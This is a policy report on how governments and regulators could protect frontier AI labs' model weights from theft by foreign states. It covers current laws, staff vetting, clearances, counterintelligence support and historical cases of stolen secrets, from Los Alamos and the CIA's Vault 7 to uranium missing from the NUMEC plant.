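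A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signatories set a "security goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop, which must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The code covers states only through that last phrase. A strict regulator could read it as including them, since a frontier lab could hardly claim in late 2026 that it doesn't expect foreign states to target it. Even then, "adequate" protection against states might mean stopping their routine operations but not the few at OC5.

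From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical firm with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, the same as its net loss from buying the security measure. Because the firm might never be caught, the expected penalty for one violation would be lower than that loss.

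The table sets the instruments side by side.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Duty to protect weights | Attackers named | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | No developer | None | None | Agencies test models' cyber abilities | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six signatories, by promise only | None in the dated commitments | None | An auditor the company hires, and its board | None |
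| Defence authorization act, section 1513 | Pentagon suppliers, through contracts | Whatever the Pentagon's framework requires | Insiders; others left to the Pentagon | The Pentagon | Mainly lost business |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish practices and follow them | "Internal or external parties" | State officials | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Modelled on California's | Modelled on California's | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
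| Illinois's act, main duties from January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Publish practices and follow them | "Internal or external parties" | A yearly independent auditor and state officials | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Adequate" protection | In the code: non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | European Commission | 3 per cent of revenue or €15 million |

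CSIS found that nearly all the state and international frameworks it examined require security measures such as protecting weights from unauthorized access. These frameworks do make companies address security, but a lab could comply with every American law in the table, apart from any Pentagon contract terms, without planning for attackers more dangerous than a criminal gang.

### China's reported plans

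Chinese officials have met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026). They have also considered using the national security law to charge people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. In April 2026, Chinese regulators had already stopped Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion.

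Harsher punishment may deter an employee from leaking, but it does not require the company to improve its defences. The discussions had also not ended the practice of giving weights away, as Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a free download in the same month as the report. A Chinese lab that publishes its weights gains nothing from a weight enclave, though it may still want to protect its training methods.

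### What Congress may add

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Trahan co-sponsors, would close the reporting gap. It would count unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill. It would also create a public federal register of large frontier developers, require them to disclose their owners to the Commerce Department, and have Congress's audit office report each year on whether AI auditors are still independent of the labs.

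Compulsory reporting would let counterintelligence officers warn other labs while the thief was still active. It would also give Congress its first figures, though incomplete ones, on how often labs' weights are stolen. It would not make theft any harder.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a second bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November 2026. It is not the same as RAND's SAFE-AI. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, bring in outside reviewers, and establish civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. States could set stricter rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions models that escape tests and hack other companies, but not foreign spies who break into AI labs.

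The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, so they could still add a clause on model weights. A clause that only copied California's wording would just give labs another document to publish. To require protection against a top state attacker, the clause would have to name SL5 or describe an OC5 operation, and set a deadline for labs to comply.

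## Can the state vet staff and run counterintelligence for labs it does not own?

Under a law requiring SL5, labs would need several things that no company can provide alone. A lab's investigators can search public records and call an applicant's former employers, but they cannot check the intelligence agencies' files. The hackers it pays to test its network are unlikely to know which methods a Chinese military unit adopted last month. If the lab catches a thief, it can sue or call the police, but it cannot tap the thief's phone, arrest accomplices, impose sanctions on the company that bought the files, or retaliate against the government behind the theft.

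American counterintelligence developed around a different set of targets. Writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith argues that the country's most sensitive technology used to sit mainly in government laboratories, military sites and a fairly small defence industry, but much of it now belongs to private companies. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, unreleased models are the most important target and companies can't secure them alone. The industry has also asked for easier dealings with national security departments, in a request quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

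President Trump has already ordered some of this help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA until 3 October to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence on threats, staging mock attacks, helping to vet staff and protecting data centres. The memorandum does not require any particular kind of help, and a lab can decline all of it. Feldman and colleagues also address their eight proposals for securing AI companies to the president. He can offer a good deal of support without waiting for Congress.

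### How the government clears a contractor's staff

The United States has trusted private companies with secrets for decades. Lockheed Martin, for example, builds classified aircraft, and its shareholders still own it. The National Industrial Security Program, created by executive order in 1993, allows this and covers about 10,000 companies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, runs most of it.

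To join the programme, a company needs a federal agency, or a contractor already in the programme, to sponsor it by confirming that its work requires classified information. DCSA then decides whether to grant a facility clearance, which covers the company as well as the building. Officials examine who owns the company, who sits on its board and where its money comes from. If a foreign investor has too much influence, the company must limit that influence, sometimes by handing the investor's votes to government-approved American directors. The company's senior manager and security officer need clearances too.

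The company then nominates employees who need access. Each fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about past jobs and homes, debts, drug use, foreign relatives and travel. Investigators compare the answers with official and commercial records, and for a top-secret clearance they usually interview the applicant and people who know them. A government official weighs the results against 13 published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and money trouble. After that, an automated system for continuous vetting monitors criminal, financial and terrorism databases and alerts officials if, for instance, a cleared engineer is arrested.

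DCSA also inspects the company. If it finds serious failures, it can withdraw the facility clearance, which stops the classified work. The state investigates the staff, monitors them for years and restricts the shareholders without owning the company.

In early 2025 a top-secret clearance took roughly eight months. Mitch and colleagues cite a news report that DCSA's backlog had fallen by 24 per cent by that May, but they still called it substantial. At the 2025 pace, a lab that applied for clearances on the day it began the SL5 Task Force's six-month switch would have its secure rooms ready before anyone was cleared to work in them. To avoid this delay, it would have to start clearing people while the building was still under construction.

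### A lab with no official secrets

Most of a frontier lab's work is not classified, and the government usually has no power to classify it. Under the executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Weights that a company trains at its own expense for its own customers do not qualify. A lab with a classified contract will have some cleared employees, but the rules they follow protect the government's information, not the company's commercial models.

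Mitch and colleagues suggest extending clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs whose work is of national interest, even if they have no federal contract. A 2010 executive order set a precedent by creating a programme for sharing classified information with state and local officials and private companies. A similar arrangement would let a lab's security chief read intelligence reports, but it would not let DCSA inspect the lab or decide who may handle its weights.

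Congress would need to pass a law for the government to vet staff and run counterintelligence at private labs. The law could designate the weights of sufficiently capable models as protected material regardless of who made them, authorize the government to investigate the people who handle them, and let an agency inspect the labs. Congress went further for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act, which treats weapon designs as restricted from the moment they exist, even if a private citizen worked them out independently.

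Copying the nuclear rule would be a mistake for AI. If the law made the weights an official secret, people without clearances would lose access to them, including nearly all non-citizens. If it also covered training methods, a researcher could commit a crime by publishing an original idea. A separate statute for AI could use DCSA's investigators without adopting the rest of the secrecy system.

It could also adopt the programme's scrutiny of investors. Several frontier labs have raised money from state funds in the Gulf, and Mitch and colleagues list investor vetting among the protections that lack a detailed technical standard.

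### Vetting without a clearance

Without such a law, labs must vet people themselves. The SL5 draft describes how they might do so using five "sensitivity levels", which range from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues consider these levels the closest that private firms can get to government clearances.

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire, and the company checks it against sources it can lawfully use. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the employee and referees. Employees at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth must also give notice when they travel, and custodians at the fifth accept restrictions on what they do after they leave the company. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13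 months at the highest. Only fifth-level staff may enter the most protected areas without an escort.

This vetting regime is demanding, but the answers it gets may be unreliable. A foreign intelligence service can supply its agent with a plausible career and friendly referees, and a private investigator has few ways to detect this. Thiergart and colleagues name three ways to bring in the government if private vetting proves inadequate: a classified contract, an information-sharing agreement, or new legal authority.

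Mitch and colleagues describe what the government could offer in more detail.

| Form of vetting | Who could undergo it | What the lab receives | What it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full security clearance | US citizens in sensitive jobs | A cleared employee under continuous vetting | A decision that the work is of national interest |
| Tailored investigation, without a clearance | Possibly foreign nationals as well | An assessment of the risk, which the lab uses to make its own decision | New legal authority and a new programme at DCSA |
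| Screening against security databases | People seeking sensitive jobs | A pass or a fail | An agency to run it |

Database screening is the quickest form of vetting and the one private industry has the most experience with. Port workers go through checks on their identity, criminal record and possible terrorist links. Chemical plants used to submit names to be checked against the terrorism watchlist, and these checks identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who were seeking access. A watchlist is much less useful against spies, because a good spy will not be on it.

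The tailored investigation suits AI labs best. It could focus on ties to foreign intelligence services and cover the many researchers who cannot hold a clearance. It is also the option that most clearly needs a new law.

Even good vetting will flag more innocent people than spies, because spies are rare. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, two of whom work for a foreign service. Vetting that catches half of all spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would, on average, flag one spy and about ten innocent people. If the lab dismissed all 11, it would lose ten innocent employees and still employ one spy.

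Vetting still has some use, because the lab could investigate the 11 further and keep them away from the weights in the meantime. But it cannot replace the enclaves and the two-person rule. Mitch and colleagues add that government records can be incomplete or out of date, and that checks aimed at spies and terrorists may miss employees who are merely careless or greedy.

### Warnings that a lab can use

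Intelligence agencies sometimes know that an attack is coming but have difficulty warning the target without revealing how they know. If the only source is an informant inside a Chinese agency, a leaked warning could get the informant killed.

One solution is to give a few people at the lab security clearances so they can read the full report in a secure room. Google already handles classified material, but newer labs may not have secure rooms. A cleared security chief may also learn which system the attackers are after but be unable to tell the engineers who maintain it.

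The other solution is a tearline, a version of the report that leaves out anything that would expose the source. Mitch and colleagues show how this could work with a phishing campaign, in which attackers send fake messages to trick employees into giving up their passwords. The intelligence agencies write a tearline describing the messages, and a lead agency passes it to every lab. The labs search their systems for signs of the campaign and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency removes the companies' names and sends the combined results to the intelligence agencies, which can then give more detail to the labs that found something. A lab benefits even if it was not the first target, and the agencies learn how far the campaign has spread.

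In practice, information-sharing has often worked less well. Mitch and colleagues' interviewees complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies wanted to be the point of contact. One industry expert said officials sent too much technical data that companies could get themselves, such as attackers' internet addresses, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. In a 2019 survey of companies that use threat intelligence, fewer than one in five named a government sharing programme as their main source.

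AI labs could get better intelligence from the government by first telling it what they need to know. A chief executive deciding whether to build an SL5 data centre needs an assessment of whether China has made stealing the company's weights a top priority, and only intelligence agencies can provide one. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single lead agency for all dealings with the labs, and suggest that CISA or the NSA may suit intelligence work better than the Commerce Department's AI centre. They also want the government to review where threats to AI labs rank among its formal intelligence priorities, because agencies will have little to warn labs about if they aren't looking for those threats.

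State ownership would make some of this easier, because more of the staff could hold clearances and the secure rooms would already exist. But the agencies would still limit who sees their secrets to protect their sources, as they already do within the government.

### Borrowing the government's hackers

Large labs already run or buy penetration tests, but government "red teams", which imitate a particular enemy, can copy methods described in classified reports and spend longer on an attack. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial engagements typically last two or three months, whereas a CISA team once spent eight months attacking a civilian federal agency as a skilled foreign state would. The longer exercise is a better guide to how a lab would fare, since real spies who get into a network try to stay there.

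The NSA and CISA already help some private organizations, including defence contractors, to detect and analyse threats for free. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes extending the NSA's existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights. Participation would be voluntary and would not change who owns the labs or data centres.

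A lab has reason to hesitate before letting government hackers in, because they may see trade secrets or customers' data, disrupt a training run, or find a weakness that leads to an investigation. Mitch and colleagues suggest beginning with "purple teaming", in which the attackers work alongside the lab's defenders, who watch each step. This test is gentler but less realistic, since a foreign intelligence service will not announce itself. It should therefore lead to an unannounced exercise once both sides have agreed on the limits.

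### How many of the staff are foreign?

Foreign researchers are the hardest to vet, and American AI depends on them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites CSET's finding that in July 2023 roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. It also cites a count in which 38 per cent of the researchers who published at the main AI conferences in 2024, wherever they worked, had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

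Those figures overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. Many foreign-born researchers have become American citizens and can hold a clearance, and some researchers who studied abroad are American by birth. The labs do not publish how many of their employees are non-citizens.

Only US citizens can receive a security clearance, so permanent residents are ineligible no matter how long they have lived in the country. The government occasionally gives a noncitizen with rare skills limited access to classified information, but not to anything top secret.

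The effect of a citizens-only rule depends on whether the lab is protecting model weights or algorithmic secrets. RAND would allow at most 20 people to copy the weights, and a large lab could probably find that many suitable citizens without losing anyone it needs. But hundreds of researchers use algorithmic secrets and create new ones every week, so applying the rule to them could remove much of the team that produces the secrets.

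Employment law also limits what a lab can do by itself. Federal law bans discrimination by national origin, and it protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from most discrimination by citizenship. Both bans have exceptions for certain government security requirements. A lab that turned away foreign applicants on its own initiative could therefore face lawsuits, but it would have a much better defence if a federal security mandate required it to do so.

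California law also makes vetting harder. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background and character must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since a suspected spy could read the assessment. Just Security suggests letting the government keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state rule for a short list of sensitive jobs.

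However, secret recommendations could end an innocent person's career. People who are refused a security clearance normally receive the reasons and can appeal. A statute on AI vetting should give lab employees similar rights, even if an independent official has to review the most sensitive evidence on their behalf.

### What export law already requires

Companies that make chips and aircraft have employed foreigners on sensitive work for decades. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. These rules are more lenient than the rules for clearances because they do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

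To comply, companies write technology control plans that specify who may see which information, how staff are screened and how the information is guarded. AI complicates this because a model can produce controlled information that nobody stored. An engineer testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon may not know what it will answer. Just Security therefore recommends recording employees' prompts and the models' responses, as well as the files employees open.

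Just Security proposes matching the vetting to the access. Most employees would need only simple checks. Those who work with unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities, would answer questions about travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. People who can move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the most thorough investigation. This follows a principle in arms export rules that nationality alone is not a reason to refuse access and that companies must look at a person's actual connections.

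Chinese citizens would still face special difficulties, because the exceptions in the export rules that let nationals of partner countries see some controlled technology without a licence have no equivalent for China. The company has to apply for a licence for each Chinese employee and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. For information covered by the arms rules, the official policy is to refuse. Just Security proposes keeping such employees out of weapons-related tests and letting them carry on with other work. That is a sensible compromise for a lab with a few such projects, but it would be harder to maintain if the rules covered more of the information in models.

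### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the government tried a much blunter approach. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June ordering it to stop any foreign national, anywhere, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

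The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use the models. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for all of them, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the outage at 18 days.

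In the letter, which Reuters obtained, the government expressed concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details. The company understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that had exposed a few minor software flaws other public models could also find.

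In both accounts, the worry was about outsiders using the models, and no Anthropic employee is accused of leaking anything. The order also covered foreign staff because export law treats an engineer in San Francisco the same as an officer in Beijing if both hold Chinese passports.

Before June, some officials had suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, but they dropped the idea from that month's executive order after companies objected, according to reporting in The Information that Just Security cites.

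The Commerce Department had sent such letters before, usually about particular customers that might be involved with weapons of mass destruction. A separate legal analysis in Just Security called this one's breadth unprecedented because it reached foreigners living in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they now needed to establish their users' nationality.

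The episode shows that the state can decide who works with a private lab's models without owning the lab. But it used that power badly because it could not distinguish a trusted foreign researcher from an unknown customer abroad. With a list of vetted employees, the Commerce Department could have exempted them. The government had offered help with vetting in NSPM-11 only a week before the letter, too late to produce such a list.

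### Would a state-owned lab be stricter?

If a lab became an ordinary part of the government, the government would probably have to remove many of its foreign researchers or write exceptions for them. Most permanent civil service jobs are open only to citizens, and work on classified models would require clearances. Some of the researchers removed might go to China, which recruits AI researchers through programmes such as Qiming.

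The government also owns laboratories with looser rules. The Energy Department owns most of its national laboratories and hires contractors to run them, and the laboratories employ foreign scientists on unclassified research. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, these laboratories screen researchers less strictly than military and intelligence bodies do because they prefer a more collegial atmosphere. The piece promotes AI tools for vetting, which is a reason to emphasize the gaps, but its example still illustrates that state ownership does not guarantee strict vetting.

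The tradeoff between strict and loose vetting is the same whether the state or a private company owns the lab. A state lab that kept its foreign researchers would need the same tailored investigations as a private one. If it dismissed them, it would be somewhat better protected against spies but would lose some of the people who keep it ahead of China. Private labs under a mandate have one advantage, because Congress could require citizenship only for the few people who control the weights and use graduated checks for the rest of the research staff. A government department could make similar exceptions, but its default rule would exclude foreigners.

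### Too few people, too little trust

All of this assumes the agencies have spare staff. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government urgently needs to rebuild its expertise. Mitch and colleagues report chronic trouble recruiting and keeping red-team staff, and cuts to CISA's team in early 2025.

The shortage is less serious for background checks than for mock attacks. If five labs each submitted 600 people, DCSA would have 3,000 extra cases. That would add at most 1.5 per cent to its spring 2025 backlog of more than 200,000, and the government could move the labs' cases to the front of the queue. An eight-month mock attack on each of the five labs every year would take 40 team-months, enough to keep more than three red teams busy all year. The government would have to hire those teams or take them away from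 testing its own networks.

NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, and to start building a reserve of outside experts. Both depend on money from Congress. Nationalization would bring the labs' own security staff into the government, if they stayed, but it would not create more investigators or hackers, and the government would have to manage the labs as well as protect them.

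Distrust may be harder to fix than staffing. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026, as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) notes, and three months later the Commerce Department sent its letter. A company with that experience has reason to wonder what officials will do with the results of a mock attack, and officials may not want to share secrets with a company they have called a risk.

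Tying facility clearances to contracts can weaken a lab's security. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies on military AI. A company that lost all its classified contracts would also lose its reason for having a facility clearance, so a dispute over how the military uses a model could leave the lab's weights more exposed to Chinese spies. The memorandum allows exceptions, including for sharing threat intelligence, but each can last no more than a year.

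Congress could prevent that by giving frontier labs a right to security support whether or not they sell to the government. It could assign the support to an agency that neither buys AI nor approves its release, and bar officials from punishing a company for a weakness found in a test if the company fixes it by the deadline. It could also make vetting and mock attacks compulsory. While these are voluntary, even the lab China most wants to steal from can refuse them if it distrusts the government.

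## Have state-owned programmes kept secrets better than regulated private firms?

For decades, the United States has both run secret programmes itself and let private companies handle its secrets under government rules. Both arrangements have failed to keep some secrets. They also overlap, because the government hires companies to run many of its own sites. Here, a programme counts as state-run if a government body owned the secret and controlled the place where people worked on it.

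| Case | Who was guarding the secret | What the thief got | Time before discovery | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1944–45 | US Army | Design of the plutonium bomb | About five years for the most important spy | Poor vetting, open discussion among scientists |
| Personnel records, 2014–15 | Office of Personnel Management | Background checks on 21.5 million people | 11 months | Years of ignored warnings, weak sign-in |
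| "Vault 7", 2016 | CIA | Hacking tools and documents | About a year | No monitoring, shared passwords |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016–17 | NSA | Hacking tools | Unknown, perhaps three years | No public explanation |
| Dongfan Chung, 1979–2006 | Rockwell and Boeing | Papers on aircraft and spacecraft | More than 25 years | An insider took paper home |
| Su Bin's hackers, 2008–14 | Boeing and other contractors | Military aircraft files | Several years | Connected company networks |
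| Australian subcontractor, 2016 | A firm of about 50 people | 30 gigabytes, some of it on the F-35 fighter | About four months | Default passwords, one IT employee |

### Spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project is the closest American precedent for a nationalized frontier lab. Los Alamos, where its scientists designed the bomb, had fences, armed guards and censors who read the mail. At least four people there still passed information to the Soviet Union. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. American codebreakers did not identify Fuchs from Soviet cables until 1949. That August the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American design, perhaps a year or two earlier than it could have without spies.

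Stricter vetting might have kept Fuchs out. American officials accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable, although British security officers had received reports that he was a communist. Another spy, Theodore Hall, was a teenage physicist with no such history for investigators to find. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he was never charged.

The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, also insisted that scientists discuss one another's work at regular meetings, because he thought isolated teams would solve problems too slowly. AI labs face the same choice between sharing algorithmic secrets among staff to work faster and restricting access to protect them, and nationalization would not remove it.

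### How the CIA lost its hacking tools

In March 2017 the website WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. An employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes the previous spring. The CIA could not determine the amount more precisely because the network that held the tools did not record what its users did.

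The employee, Joshua Schulte, was a programmer in the unit that built the tools. His first trial ended without a verdict on the main charges, but a second jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in 2024.

The government had vetted everyone on that network, but users shared administrators' passwords, nothing effective stopped them from copying files to portable disks, and old data stayed available indefinitely. The review blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security", a problem that a technology start-up could also have.

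The case also weakens the argument that a state owner would consider the whole country's losses when setting its security budget. The CIA's hacking unit was part of the government, yet it put building new weapons ahead of protecting them. Its managers had their own deadlines, and the agency let such units largely oversee themselves. Even so, the network had met every CIA requirement in force at the time.

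The thief seems to have missed the best material, the finished versions of the tools, which sat in a better-protected folder called Gold. The CIA concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got Gold, partly because it ran to several terabytes and was therefore harder to take out. This modestly supports limiting how much data can leave a weight enclave, though Gold's extra protection may have mattered more than its size.

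### Other losses from government networks

The NSA, which both sides of the nationalization debate want to help AI labs, has lost hacking tools too. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them, and some of the files appeared to date from 2013. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which was built on one of these tools, disabled computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The US government blamed North Korea for the attack but has never said publicly who took the tools.

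While looking for the source of a leak, investigators found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had been taking secret files home for some 20 years. They recovered about 50 terabytes of data. Martin pleaded guilty to keeping secret material, but prosecutors did not accuse him of giving it to anyone. If the weights of a 2-terabyte model had been on the same systems, he could have taken them without anyone noticing, since they would have been about one twenty-fifth the size of what he took.

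The theft of the clearance files that Aschenbrenner mentioned was less sophisticated. Hackers whom American officials linked to China used a contractor's password to get into the Office of Personnel Management in May 2014, and the agency did not find them until April 2015. A 2016 report by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff blamed managers for ignoring their inspector general's warnings for years. The agency had not required most users to give a second proof of identity besides a password, a protection that RAND puts at SL1.

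A more recent intrusion shows the value of separating networks. In July 2025 hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to breach the National Nuclear Security Administration, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons. A person familiar with the attack knew of no loss of classified or sensitive information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025). According to CSIS, classified weapons systems run on closed, air-gapped networks, which are less exposed than the research networks around them but not immune to attack.

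Hackers also used SharePoint flaws to breach the Kansas City plant that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers breach Kansas City nuclear weapons facility via Microsoft SharePoint flaws* dates the breach to August, weeks after Microsoft released a fix. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* puts the first exploitation on 18 July, the day before the fix. The breach shows that the plant was slow to install the fix only if the August date is right, because no fix existed on 18 July.

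The government owns the Kansas City plant, but Honeywell runs it. That August, Honeywell also settled a case over classified information that had reached staff without the right clearance or a need to know, according to the Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025).

### What thieves took from defence contractors

Private contractors have also lost large amounts of data. In 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics. They had not reached the most sensitive material, which the programme kept on computers with no internet connection. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, said it knew of no loss of classified information.

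Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping two hackers in China choose targets at American defence companies. Court records show that the hackers boasted of stealing 630,000 files on Boeing's C-17 transport aircraft and also sought data on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. The C-17 files came to about 65 gigabytes, roughly half the size of the reduced copy of a model that RAND's limits on outgoing data are meant to stop.

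A big contractor also depends on the security of much smaller ones. The Australian firm in the table had accounts whose password was the same as the username. The law required it to protect the export-controlled information it held, but nobody had checked well enough to find the passwords. An AI lab's suppliers could expose it in the same way.

Clearances also failed to stop determined insiders. Chung, an engineer who held a secret clearance at Rockwell and later at Boeing, worked for China for decades. When federal agents searched his house in 2006, they found more than 250,000 pages of company documents.

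### Eleven years of stealth

The best example of a private company keeping a state's secrets is Lockheed's work on stealth aircraft, which are designed so that radar has difficulty detecting them. Lockheed's first test aircraft flew in December 1977. The Air Force did not confirm that the F-117 attack aircraft existed until November 1988, by which time Lockheed had built dozens and the Air Force had been flying them for years.

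Lockheed had a lot of government help in keeping the project secret. The Air Force decided who could know about it, cleared the employees and provided remote bases in Nevada. This was close to a security mandate with full state support. The government was also the only customer, so Lockheed didn't have to serve millions of members of the public, as AI labs do.

The secrecy had gaps. A congressional inquiry in 1986 found that Lockheed could not account for hundreds of classified documents. The same year, a toy company sold a model kit of the "stealth fighter". Enthusiasts knew that such an aircraft existed but not what it looked like, and the kit got the shape badly wrong.

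Some of the underlying physics was public. Lockheed's engineers used a method for calculating radar reflections that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, published in 1962. They kept secret that the method could lead to a practical aircraft, and how it did so. Such knowledge is hard to contain once people leave. Noshir Gowadia, who worked on the B-2 stealth bomber at Northrop, another contractor, later helped China design an exhaust nozzle to make a cruise missile harder to detect. A jury convicted him in 2010, more than 20 years after he left Northrop.

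### Why Congress gave up its nuclear monopoly

Nuclear technology allows a closer comparison, because the government has tried both state and private control of it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as creating a virtual government monopoly. Private companies could work as contractors for the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) but could not use atomic energy for their own business.

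Congress changed course only eight years later because it feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build civilian reactors first and win influence in countries short of energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened much of the technical data to industry and let private companies operate reactors under licence. To get a construction permit, an applicant had to show that its design was acceptably safe. It then had to show that the finished plant met the requirements before it could load fuel.

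Congress ended the government's monopoly on civilian nuclear technology partly because it feared losing a race, which complicates the use of nuclear weapons as a precedent for nationalizing AI. But it kept the weapons in government hands, and thought civilian reactors could be separated from them. People disagree about whether a frontier model is more like a reactor or a bomb, since the same weights can be used to write software for a bank and to attack a foreign network.

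The government at first owned the nuclear fuel and leased it to the companies. In August 1964 the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act let the companies own it, and private ownership of power-reactor fuel became compulsory in 1973. "Special nuclear material" means plutonium and the kinds of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, including the highly enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb.

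### The uranium missing from Apollo

By the mid-1960s, one private plant had lost track of a large amount of government uranium. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) processed highly enriched uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) found a shortage there in a 1965 inventory and by early 1966 had put the total at 178 kilograms, according to Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*. Known processing losses could explain all but 93.8 kilograms. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb.

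*A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation* (Altman, Hockert and Quinn, 1980) reconstructs how the company guarded its plant in 1964. Its licence allowed it to hold more than 8,600 kilograms of uranium in the category that needed the most protection. At night, one guard covered both the plant and the office building, with a revolver, five bullets and no radio. Nobody searched employees as they left, apart from occasional checks of their lunch boxes. A metal screen covered one opening in a storage vault, and an auditor bent it open in 15 seconds without tools.

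At the time, AEC regulations did not require physical security. The AEC required it only through its contracts, which applied its internal manual to uranium it supplied. In October 1964 the AEC dropped even those requirements for unclassified material if the company holding it would pay for any losses. A 1966 inspection found that NUMEC still met the old requirements for such material, so a plant could evidently follow the manual and still be easy to rob.

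Making the company pay for missing uranium gave it too little reason to be careful. The AEC valued 61 missing kilograms from one contract at $736,600, or about $12,000 a kilogram. At that price, a company that lost enough uranium for a bomb owed the government roughly $300,000, while the harm to everyone else could be far greater. A security mandate for AI labs would have to correct the same gap between what a company owes and the harm it can cause.

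What happened to the uranium is still uncertain. NUMEC blamed processing losses, and some of the missing uranium had surely stuck to equipment or gone out with the waste. Others suspect that people connected with the plant sent it to Israel's weapons programme. In 1968 four Israelis with ties to intelligence visited the plant with the AEC's approval. The CIA reportedly found traces of uranium near an Israeli reactor, of a kind that only the American government made and that NUMEC had handled. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, denied that anyone had diverted uranium, and prosecutors never charged him.

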